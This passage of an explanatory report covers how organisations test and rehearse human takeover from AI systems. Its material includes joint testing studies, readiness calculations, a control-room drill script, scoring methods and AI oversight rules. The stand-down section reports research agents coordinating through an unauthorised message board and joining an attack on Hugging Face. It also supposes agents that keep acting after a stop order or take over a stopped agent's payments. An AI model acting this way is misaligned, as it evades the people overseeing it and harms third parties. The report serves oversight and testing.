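When the AI got cases wrong that participants handled easily by themselves, they consistently made the same mistakes, rating emergencies as non-emergencies and the reverse. A sensible manager would have expected them to catch those mistakes. Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that people couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and that the prediction had changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers don't think the participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

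Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated old cases instead of treating anyone. The AI only gave advice, so nobody took authority back from it. The experiment tested whether people realise a handover is necessary, which has to happen before they can order one. If the operators in the ice storm had believed the green map, being able to reroute power by hand would not have helped.

### Testing people and AI together

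Morey and colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing. Testers choose cases of increasing difficulty from the actual work, making sure the AI does well on some, moderately well on others and badly on the rest. People then work through the cases with the AI, and the testers report the results separately for each level of AI performance. Comparing these results with how the same people perform without the AI shows where it helps and where it harms.

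The table shows what such a test might reveal in the control room, using invented figures for the percentage of decisions that turn out to be right.

| AI's performance | Share of all decisions | AI alone | Operators alone | Operators with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 95% | 70% | 93% |
| Middling | 8% | 60% | 70% | 66% |
| Bad | 2% | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Overall | 100% | 90% | 70% | 89% |

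Overall, operators get 89% of decisions right with the AI and 70% without it. But when it is most important for them to overrule the AI, they are right only a quarter of the time. Testing the AI and the operators separately wouldn't reveal this either, because each would score respectably, and someone would probably assume that operators would still get 70% of decisions right when the AI was wrong.

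Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. If so, managers can't choose a takeover team from its members' CVs. They also call joint testing the only reliable way at present to predict how well people and AI will perform together. They developed the method, so their claim should be discounted somewhat, and they admit that it is slow, expensive and hard to do without expertise. More persuasively, they advise testers to concentrate on whether people can recognise and recover from failures nobody expected, rather than just correcting the faults a test finds, because no test finds every fault and corrections can introduce new ones.

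### What two good years show

Good results are not evidence that a team can handle a handover, because the AI would have produced them either way. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the operators could take over. The AI would have rerouted the power and the grid would have had two good years whether or not they could. The record is equally likely in both cases, so after reading it the manager should still put the chance at 50%.

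A realistic rehearsal is different because its result depends on whether the team is ready. Suppose a ready team would pass one 90% of the time and an unready team 30% of the time. After one pass, the chance that the operators are ready rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

After three passes, the probability that the team is ready is 96%, if the rehearsals differ enough for each to count as separate evidence. One failure would lower it from 50% to about 13%. So the manager can learn more about the team's readiness from a single afternoon with the AI switched off than from two years of excellent operation.

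An uneventful record may still contain small interventions, such as an operator vetoing a plan for a good reason, and these are evidence about the operators. The record is also good evidence about the AI, and a manager may reasonably conclude from it that handovers will be rare. But the manager would be wrong to credit the operators with the AI's reliability. If anything, two years without a single intervention is a slight reason to lower the estimate of the operators' readiness, because they have had no practice in that time.

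This step also means that part of the argument doesn't depend on the research on skill. Even if every skill lasted for decades, a team that had never handed over would have no recent evidence that it could, so nobody would know whether it was ready.

### Confidence without measurement

Showing that such teams *overrate* themselves, rather than merely lack evidence, requires comparing what they believe with what they can do. The most cited comparison of this kind is about speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly assigned whether AI was allowed on each task.

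Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were further off than the developers, predicting that AI would save 38% or 39%.

The small change in the developers' estimate, from 24% to 20%, matters most for handovers, because it shows that many hours of working both with and without AI barely corrected their view. A likely reason is that each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. The control room operators are in a worse position, since they have worked only one way for two years.

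The slowdown result is out of date because the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment that began in August 2025. For ten developers from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

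METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then but considers the new figures unreliable, because many people no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. An organisation that asks for volunteers to rehearse without its AI should expect the same problem, and would learn least about the people who depend on it most.

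The gap between believed and measured productivity may have persisted after the slowdown ended, but there is little evidence. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median answers were that it made them three times as fast and made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that has collected both estimates and measurements of AI's effect on productivity from the same people.

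METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap and had become more careful, although they may also do different kinds of work. If that explanation is right, showing people a measurement can make their confidence more accurate.

### Why confidence is the weakest link

All this evidence about handovers is indirect, and some of it weakens the claim that unpractised teams overrate their readiness. The developers in the 2025 trial overrated how much AI helped them, so they underrated how well they would do without it compared with how they did with it. The developers who refused to work by hand in the later experiment don't seem overconfident about it either. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial supports the claim that people misjudge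 a difference they never see measured, but it does not show that they overrate their unaided work.

The claim that operators stay confident is the weakest of the five steps, because very little published research seems to test it directly for taking over from AI. Researchers could do so by asking operators to predict how quickly and how well they would take over, then switching off the AI and comparing the predictions with their performance.

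A weaker version of the argument doesn't require confidence to rise. Suppose the operators were right 90% of the time when they last rerouted power by hand, but would now be right 70% of the time. If they still expect to be right 90% of the time, they overrate themselves by 20 percentage points. They would avoid this only if their confidence fell as fast as their skill, and it is hard to see what would lower it when they never have to do the work.

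Managers' confidence may matter more than operators', because managers set the triggers. In the earlier example, a manager who mistakes the unpractised team for a practised one will set the trigger at a 15% chance of AI error instead of 41%, and order handovers that do more harm than leaving the AI in charge. An organisation can also become overconfident by rehearsing badly, as the US Army did when it treated routine drills as enough preparation for Patriot crews.

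### When the first handover comes

A team's first real handover will probably come under pressure, because the conditions that cause an AI to fail often make work harder for people too. The ice storm that froze the sensors also set the phones ringing. In San Francisco, the blackout that triggered help requests from Waymo's cars also gridlocked the streets. Air France 447's pilots had to take over in bad weather, at night, with the captain out of the cockpit.

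Handovers don't always happen in difficult conditions. The wholesaler's payment agent failed at eleven on an ordinary morning, and any AI has to stop for maintenance now and then. An organisation can also schedule its first handover by switching the AI off on a calm day. The argument therefore applies to teams that never practise only because they have left the timing to chance.

A more serious objection is that better AI makes failures rarer, which may outweigh any decline in the operators' performance. Suppose an early system needs 12 handovers a year and its well-practised operators botch 10% of them, or 1.2 a year. Its successor needs only one handover a year, but the operators are out of practice and botch 60%, or 0.6 a year. Botched handovers have halved, even though each handover is six times as likely to go wrong. The US Air Force's ground-collision system is a real example of this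 trade-off. According to the National Academies, it has saved several lives but may make pilots more complacent.

The objection is right that fading skill is rarely a good enough reason to keep a worse AI. But the calculation assumes that all failures do equal harm, and the failures that remain may be the worst. If each does three times as much harm as the old ones did, the successor's expected harm is 50% higher than the early system's. The objection is also no reason to believe that the organisation's operators still botch only 10% of handovers. If the organisation knows the figure is 60%, it can pay for practice, build a better safe state or accept the risk openly.

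### Individuals and whole teams

Almost all of this research tested people individually. The nurses each reviewed cases alone, and the endoscopists and developers worked on their own patients and projects. In a control room, several people have to take over together, and some failures happen only in groups.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of whole teams. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In part of each game the AI could answer by itself, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut the team out of the question. Teams could "mute" an AI they no longer trusted. A muted AI could no longer answer but kept making suggestions in the rest of the game, so muting moved it from acting to advising. Teams decided whether to mute an AI mostly by its recent accuracy.

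In the other part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw what two AIs suggested, and then gave a final answer. People and AI together did better than either alone. The share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds, which Gor and colleagues credit to practice. Some of the improvement might have come from the weaker teams dropping out before the knockout games that ended the tournaments.

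When the players' first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer, they ignored a correct suggestion from the other AI roughly 60% of the time. This was the teams' most persistent mistake, and highly skilled teams were particularly prone to it. Gor and colleagues attribute it to the players' overconfidence in their first judgment. The AIs' confidence ratings didn't help, because they were barely better than chance at showing who was right when people and AI disagreed.

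The trivia tournaments show that teams can get better at deciding when to rely on an AI, and that skilled teams can still agree on a mistake. They don't show how a team would do if it lost its AI after using it for two years, because the players used their own knowledge in every round and had no chance to get out of practice. The tournaments also didn't involve emergencies such as injured patients or overheating lines.

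That test would have to involve the whole team, because a team can be less ready than each of its members. Suppose taking over the grid requires one operator to reroute power, another to keep in touch with the field crews, and the supervisor to decide who loses supply. If each has a 90% chance of doing their part, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three succeed is 73%. The chance is lower if the operator talking to the crews doesn't know which readings the other operator needs, and testing each person alone wouldn't reveal that problem.

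## Planning, running and scoring a rehearsal

A *rehearsal* is a practised handover under realistic conditions. It can show a team that one operator doesn't know which readings another needs, so that they don't first discover this during an ice storm. Rehearsals range from a conversation around a table to live work with the AI switched off. A rehearsal helps only if people can apply its lessons in a real handover, and that depends heavily on what the organisers allow to go wrong.

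### What each form can reveal

The table compares the main forms for the control room. The costs are illustrative.

| Form | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Decisions with no owner or two owners, missing phone numbers | How long anything takes, and whether people can do it | Six people for two hours | People leave overconfident |
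| Simulator | Whether the crew notices trouble, how fast it takes over and how well it then decides | Faults in the real logins, phones and displays | A day per crew, plus a week to build the first scenario | Habits that suit only the simulator |
| Live work with the AI advising only, or off | Whether logins, staffing and the supplier's support work | Failures too dangerous to create on purpose | A second crew on standby | A real blackout |

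The tabletop exercise should come first because it is cheap and finds the simplest faults. For example, someone asks who can cut off the industrial estate if the AI freezes at 3 AM. If two people give different names, the authority table needs correcting before anyone books a simulator. A tabletop is a poor test of timing, though, because a crew can describe a perfect handover in five minutes and then need half an hour to carry it out.

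A live exercise can expose problems that a simulator with its own logins would miss, such as an operator's expired switching password. The organisers might choose a calm morning, limit the AI to giving advice in one district for an hour, and agree beforehand on what would end the exercise early. They should not secretly feed false readings to an AI that is running a real grid, so most surprises belong in the simulator. Live exercises are better for checking access and staffing. For AI agents, a copy of the system with test accounts can serve as the simulator.

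### What makes practice carry over

Telling people that an automated aid can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft's life support with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. The researchers warned all of them that the aid might fail. During training, it then missed two of the ten faults for about half the students and caught all ten for the rest.

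In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the miss before the situation became extremely critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the first group's figure fell to 22% and the second's stayed at 18%. Experiencing one miss had apparently prepared the first group better than the warning had.

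The experience didn't protect the students against a different kind of failure. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students ordered the repair it suggested, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked up everything they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. People who had met false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. The groups were small, but the two results are consistent. A control room crew that has rehearsed only frozen sensors may be no better prepared for an AI that proposes a bad plan from good readings.

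Practice can also be too narrow when it presents a failure in only one form. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies in the form they knew from training, and every pilot responded correctly. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Geven attributes this to predictable drills, which don't give pilots practice in recognising an emergency. Casner advised trainers to "change it up and sometimes take them by surprise." This advice is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it didn't compare two ways of training.

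A Dutch simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots did test it. For half an hour, the pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten knew which failure was coming and practised each type in one block. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the failures came in mixed order, at different moments and in different winds. Everyone then faced a surprise flight that combined engine and rudder trouble. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten.

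The unpredictable group had generally taken longer to identify the failures during practice, so an organiser who judged the training by how smoothly it went would have chosen the worse method. But the two groups did about equally well with an unrelated surprise, a false speed reading. The tests came soon after practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted a month.

Practice also helps drivers, most clearly with carrying out a takeover. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 48 new drivers received one of three kinds of training. Lessons about the car's limits and the driver's responsibilities were enough to speed up reactions. Drivers who also practised takeovers steered more smoothly and spent less time on long looks away from the road. In another simulator study, *Impact of training and in-vehicle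 task performance on manual control recovery*, more elaborate training sped up emergency responses among 113 drivers. In *Fully Automated Driving* (2016), drivers who trusted the car more reacted more slowly after simple practice, but not after elaborate practice.

Experience outside formal training also seems to help. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people. They found a lower risk of slow, unsafe takeovers among people who had made such transitions before and were familiar with automated vehicles. This is weaker evidence than the training experiments, because people who already know these cars may differ from other drivers in other ways.

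It is less clear that training helps people decide *when* to take over. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments with 60 drivers each. Every type of training improved drivers' knowledge of driver-assistance systems, but there was no evidence that any type made drivers significantly better at switching the systems off where they wouldn't work reliably. By contrast, *Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program* (Roberts, Hanson and colleagues, 2024) found that drivers in that programme took back control more effectively at the automation's limits than drivers who had studied a user manual, though only 36 people took part, divided among three groups.

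A review of older research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training can't prevent imperfect decision aids from misleading people, even experts. The 74% who accepted the wrong diagnosis fit that conclusion. But the drop from 80% to 18% shows that the right experience can prevent many errors, so the review is a better argument against relying on rehearsal alone than against rehearsing.

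Organisers should therefore vary both the kind of failure and the form it takes. Surprise seems to help because people have to work out what is wrong, and a crew can practise that without being shocked every time. The evidence for this is reasonably good for individuals over a few hours or days, but there is little evidence on how long the benefit lasts or on whole teams.

### Choosing scenarios, people and dates

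Organisers can draw scenarios from the authority table. With four operating states, there are 12 possible changes from one state to another, counting both directions, and most organisations will have practised very few of them. The organisers can start with the changes that would do the most harm if they went badly, and give preference to those that rarely happen in ordinary work. A crew whose AI stops for maintenance every month, for example, already gets practice at an orderly shutdown.

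For each change, the organisers should prepare several versions of the exercise in which the AI shuts down, stops responding or confidently gives bad advice. They can also vary the weather, the time of day and which crew members are absent. In some versions, the right decision should be to leave the AI in charge. Otherwise crews will learn to take over at every odd reading, and will carry that habit into real work.

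Everyone named in the table should take part, including deputies and the night shift. The managers who set the triggers should also take part, as should the supplier's engineers if they are the only people who can switch the AI to giving advice. Assigning people by rota will include those who would not volunteer to work without the AI.

Outside organisations need to take part too. A dispatcher could have discovered the long waits on Waymo's emergency line in San Francisco by ringing it during a simulated surge, but employees phoning each other would not have. For the control room, the obvious partners are the field crews, the hospital, and the ambulance and fire services.

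The training studies include no guidance on how often to rehearse. A sensible start, subject to any legal minimum, would be a tabletop exercise every quarter and after each change to the AI, two simulator exercises a year for each crew, and one live exercise before winter. Organisers can adjust this schedule based on the results. If a crew's first attempt in October is much worse than its last attempt in April, six months between exercises is too long. Organisers can see this decline only if they score the first attempt of the day, before the crew has warmed up.

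### A 60-minute exercise

This exercise takes place in a simulator with two operators, their supervisor and an on-call manager. An ambulance dispatcher and a field crew phone in, a director runs the scenario, and two observers take notes. Under the authority table, the senior operator is the supervisor's deputy, and the AI counts as unavailable once ten substations have stopped updating. Authority over rerouting and the batteries then passes to the operators.

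| Minute | What happens | What the observers look for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI reroutes power while the operators plan next week's repairs | How the crew normally works |
| 5 | Three northern substations stop updating. The map stays green and no alarm sounds | When anyone notices |
| 8 | The supervisor leaves to take a call and stops answering messages | Whether anyone says who is in charge |
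| 11 | Six more substations freeze, making nine. A field crew reports ice on line 14 | Whether anyone compares the report with the map |
| 14 | A tenth substation freezes for 40 seconds, then recovers | Whether the crew treats this as the trigger, and who decides |
| 17 | The AI opens a switch that adds load to line 14, which will reach its limit at minute 29 | Whether anyone questions the move |
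| 19 | The tenth substation fails for good, so rerouting and the batteries need new deciders at once | Who takes each job, and whether they say so |
| 21 | The dispatcher asks whether the hospital will keep its power | How long the phone rings, and whether the answer is right |
| 24 | The manager tells an operator to cut off the industrial estate, without mentioning the deputy | Whether the operator obeys or checks |
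| 29 | Line 14 disconnects unless the crew has relieved it | What the crew does next |
| 35 | The director announces that six hours have passed. The sensors work and the supervisor is back | Whether the deputy gives a briefing before handing over |
| 38 | The AI recommends moves while the operators decide. One relies on a switch that the crew set by hand | Whether anyone catches the mistake |
| 46 | The crew may return rerouting to the AI if it judges the AI ready | Whether the crew briefs the AI and checks its next actions |
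| 52 | The crew may return the batteries too | Whether everyone knows what the AI now controls |
| 56 | Each person writes down, alone, who held each decision at minutes 16, 20, 25 and 48 | Where the answers differ |
| 60 | The exercise ends | |

There is no single right decision at minute 14. A crew could defend either taking over early or keeping the AI in charge while checking its readings, so the observers should judge the crew's reasons. If the crew takes over early, the director can still run minute 19 by having the field crew and the battery site phone with urgent problems at the same moment. The director also adjusts the later events, for example by having the AI's harmful order already in the queue when the crew takes over.

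The manager's call at minute 24 tests for a subtler problem, which is two people making the same decision. This happens if the operator simply obeys the manager, who in this control room may veto a decision to cut off customers or change who makes it, but has done neither.

The discussion afterwards could start with the answers from minute 56, since people often don't realise they disagreed. When the exercise is repeated, the tenth substation might recover and stay up, or the deputy might be the one who disappears.

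### Scoring the handovers

The results in this table are invented, but a crew could collect all of them from recordings, the simulator's log and the written answers.

| Measure | How to take it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until everyone agrees who decides | From minute 19 until all accounts name the same person | Rerouting 3 min, batteries 6 min |
| Time with nobody deciding | Gaps on a timeline of who held each decision | 50 s |
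| Time with two deciders | Overlaps on the same timeline | 80 s |
| Decision quality in the first five minutes | Two experts, who don't know the outcome, rate each decision on what the crew could have known | 4 of 7 sound |
| Information lost | Facts on the director's list that the new decider doesn't know two minutes after taking over | 3 of 10 |
| Time to restore | From minute 35 until the AI has authority again and a correct picture of the grid | 19 min |

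The first measure is the hardest to take. Observers could pause the simulator at minute 20 and ask everyone, "Who is deciding?", but the question would prompt the crew to agree on an answer. Recordings and written answers are less exact but interfere less.

These results shouldn't be combined into a single score. A crew could agree in ten seconds by letting the loudest person take charge, and then make seven bad decisions. Returning authority quickly is also a poor result if the AI still has the wrong position for a switch, so the last measure runs until the AI's information is correct.

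The figures can be used in the simple rule for when a handover is worthwhile. The recordings help to estimate *T*, the minutes the crew needs to catch up, and the experts' ratings *h*, the crew's chance of being wrong. Seven decisions are far too few for a reliable *h*, so the organisers should pool results from several exercises. They can also run the same scenario with the simulated AI left in charge. If the AI does better than the crew, the trigger may be too sensitive for that crew.

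Before the exercise, each participant should predict how long the handover will take and how many early decisions will be sound, so the organisers can compare confidence with performance.

### How little a few successes prove

Suppose a crew fails a fraction *p* of its handovers. The chance that it gets through *n* independent drills without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, known as the 95% upper limit:

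*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Ten clean drills put an upper limit of 26% on the crew's failure rate, with 95% confidence, because a crew that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of ten clean drills. The actual rate may be much lower. With one failure in the ten, the limit rises to 39%.

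This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which three passes made a team 96% likely to be ready, because that calculation allowed only two kinds of team, ready and unready. Three passes are good evidence that a team is not the unready kind, but they barely help to distinguish a team that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in a hundred.

At two exercises a year, one crew would need five years to reach ten drills and almost thirty to reach 59, by which time most of its members would have left. Five crews exercising every month would reach 60 in a year, but their combined record would reflect average performance, so a weak crew could go unnoticed. The drills also have to be independent, because ten repetitions of one familiar scenario provide closer to one drill's worth of evidence than ten. None of these figures apply to emergencies harder than the exercises.

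Recording the crew's time in each drill is more informative than recording only whether it passed. A crew that relieved line 14 with ten seconds to spare in all ten exercises has the same pass record as one that had five minutes to spare each time, but much less room for delay.

### Stand-down drills for AI agents

A *stand-down drill* tests whether AI agents have lost their access and stopped acting after being ordered to stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that agents should get no access to systems until an organisation is sure they will obey such an order. The article distinguishes an agent's AI model from its *harness*, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. If the harness still lets the agent act, the agent's agreement to stop is little evidence that it has stopped.

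The article also says that agents must be tested as a team, and cites an incident from July 2026. During OpenAI's internal security tests, roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, but testing them one at a time could not have shown what they would do together.

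The food wholesaler could run its drill on a copy of its systems, with the agents for payments, stock and lorries all busy. The director gives the order when a payment is half made and one agent has just started another. Staff then try each agent's credentials themselves and watch the test accounts for a full work cycle. They record the time of the last action, what was left unfinished, and anything that happened without permission after the order.

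A second version stops only the payment agent. If the stock agent then starts paying suppliers because deliveries depend on payment, the wholesaler has withdrawn one agent's authority without stopping the payments. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this either.

Software can run 59 stand-down drills overnight, which is a big advantage over exercises with people. The drills should still vary in task, timing and combination of agents, and the count should start again with each new version of the model or harness. A clean record covers only the agents, so a separate rehearsal should test whether the clerks can then pay the urgent invoices by hand.

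### Military trials in 2025 and 2026

Accounts of several recent military trials report no tests of losing an AI. In the US Air Force's DASH 3 trial, operators worked with AI tools that drew up battle plans. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, describes measurements of the plans' speed and quality, but no test in which operators lost the tools or authority changed hands. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, which covers all three DASH trials of 2025, doesn't mention one either.

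The DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people announced its effects, such as a closed airfield. The Air Force calls this "white carding." The organiser of a handover exercise could use it to announce the loss of an AI without building a fault into the software.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a US Army War College wargame in July 2025 in which a team adopted an AI's flawed plan. After half an hour the players saw that they lacked the resources for it, but one still answered, "The machine said it was okay." The game showed how hard it can be to abandon an AI's advice, though it did not test a handover. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend breaking models in training before planners rely on them.

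The flight simulator study by Paul and colleagues involved a change of authority, but did not test what happens if the AI fails after pilots accept its offer to take over.

### Rehearsals that mislead or do harm

A rehearsal can easily mislead if the crew knows the date, the fault and the expected answer in advance, because it then tests memory. Organisers have reasons to prefer such exercises, since failures are embarrassing and smooth exercises finish sooner. If no crew ever fails, the programme is probably too easy. It helps to have someone outside the control room's management choose the scenario, and to respond to a first failure with training instead of blame.

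Practice can also teach the wrong response. In November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after the first officer's rudder movements broke off the aircraft's tail fin. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed parts of the airline's upset-recovery training as contributing factors. It found that a simulator exercise could have led the first officer to overestimate the effects of another aircraft's wake. The Flight Safety Foundation also notes that pilots may become disoriented when a simulator's motion doesn't match what they see. Someone with experience of the real equipment should therefore check that the simulator responds as the equipment would.

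Live exercises can disrupt the work they are supposed to protect, as Knight Capital's leftover test data did in 2011. A control room should cancel a live exercise if the weather worsens or the standby crew is short-staffed. Everyone involved needs to know a phrase that means a problem is real.

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat an exercise as real. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and American air-defence aircraft took off in response. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. The aircraft, which carried no nuclear weapons, returned, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

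Eurasia Review describes how AI could make this easier to repeat. In its hypothetical example, one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost, an officer sees three matching reports, all based on one invented event. The same thing could happen in a control room whose AI reads old messages for background. The AI could retrieve a simulated log entry saying "line 9 is safe to switch on" a week after it was written, when a crew is working on line 9.

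The article recommends using labels that survive copying and summarising, and giving training agents access that expires and can't authorise real operations. It also recommends testing the boundary by removing a label or sending a simulated order towards a protected system to see what blocks it. For the control room, the order should be harmless, such as a request to open a switch that doesn't exist.

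## What laws and standards require

A rule on overseeing AI can require an organisation to make it possible for people to take over, to train those people, or to have them show in practice that they can do it. In the ice storm, a manual switching panel would have met the first requirement, a day's course would have met the second, and only a real or rehearsed takeover would have met the third. Rules written for AI mostly require no more than training, while older rules for power grids, airlines and finance require practice.

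The table compares six AI rules with three older ones. The EU AI Act will bind suppliers and users of AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) is a voluntary specification from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) binds the US armed forces. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has issued guidance on human-AI teaming, and California's AB 1777 covers driverless cars. The older rules are one from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, one from the FAA, and DORA, the EU's law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems.

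| Rule | Takeover possible | Training | Proof in practice | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Yes, Article 26(2) | No | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Yes, clauses 5.1 and 6.5 to 6.7 | Not its subject | Of the system, clause 9 | Voluntary |
| NIST framework | Yes, Manage 2.4 | Yes, Map 3.4 | Assessment, but no drill | Voluntary |
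| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, 1.2.a(3)(c) | Yes, 2.9.b(7) | Before fielding, for some weapons, 4.1.d(1) | 2023 text, with an update ordered in June 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Yes, for Level 2 systems | Yes | No regular drill | Guidance |
| California AB 1777 and related rules | Responders must be able to reach staff | Not in AB 1777 | Real calls, against a 30-second limit | In force since July 2026 |
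| NERC EOP-005-3, EOP-006-3 and EOP-008-2 | Yes | Yes, every year | Yes, drills and a timed test | Binding |
| FAA 14 CFR 25.1329, 121.423 and 121.441 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simulators | Binding |
| DORA, Articles 11, 13 and 24 to 26 | Backup systems, not always people | Yes | Yes, every year | Binding since January 2025 |

### Where the AI rules stop

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to override its output and stop it in a safe state. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, has the same wording.

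Neither article mentions a drill, but together they might make one compulsory. Suppliers may identify oversight measures for users to carry out, and users must follow the supplier's instructions. If those instructions required two takeover drills a year, a grid operator would struggle to treat them as optional, although it could point out that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff. Few suppliers will want to include such an instruction, because it would make their product look expensive and unreliable.

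The Act's preamble deals more directly than its articles with the hard part of a handover, which is deciding when it should happen. A passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for systems to help people decide "if, when and how to intervene", which is the purpose of a well-chosen trigger. Article 26 also requires an organisation to suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk, but does not require a fallback. A grid operator could comply with both articles for years and still be unable to suspend its AI without cutting off customers' power.

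None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

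The Act also gives systems already on the market a grace period, whose scope the Omnibus clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, the Act applies to those systems only after a significant change in their design. An AI that a control room bought in 2026 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, even though its operators would have had the longest time to get out of practice.

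ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines more exactly what a takeover needs. A system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. The AI in the ice storm met neither condition, because its map was frozen and it reopened a switch that an operator had closed. The specification also classes uncertain states as unsafe, so twelve silent substations would put the AI in an unsafe state even if every line were fine.

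ISO/IEC defines the transfer of control as a change in who holds the *control points*, such as switches and software functions. That is closer to physical control than to decision authority. The controller may also be another machine. The standard has clauses on uncertainty during a transfer, on its cost and on verification, but the verification is of the system's controllability. A test could show that the switching system accepts manual orders within a second, even though the crew might need half an hour to work out which orders to send.

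NIST's framework calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for organisations to define, assess and document processes for operator proficiency. It doesn't specify the method of assessment, so an organisation could use a surprise takeover drill or a multiple-choice quiz.

EASA's concept paper divides human-AI teaming, its Level 2, into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI performs set tasks towards the person's goal. In collaboration, the person and the AI share a goal and can reallocate tasks as conditions change, so this type most needs an authority table. People can override the AI in both. The paper is for applicants seeking design approval, so it gives more guidance on interfaces and explanations than on how often a pilot or air traffic controller should practise without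 the AI.

### The Pentagon's one-off demonstration

Directive 3000.09 comes closer to requiring proof than the other AI rules do. Before the armed forces field certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the training, interfaces and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The services must also certify that operators have been trained, and review that training periodically.

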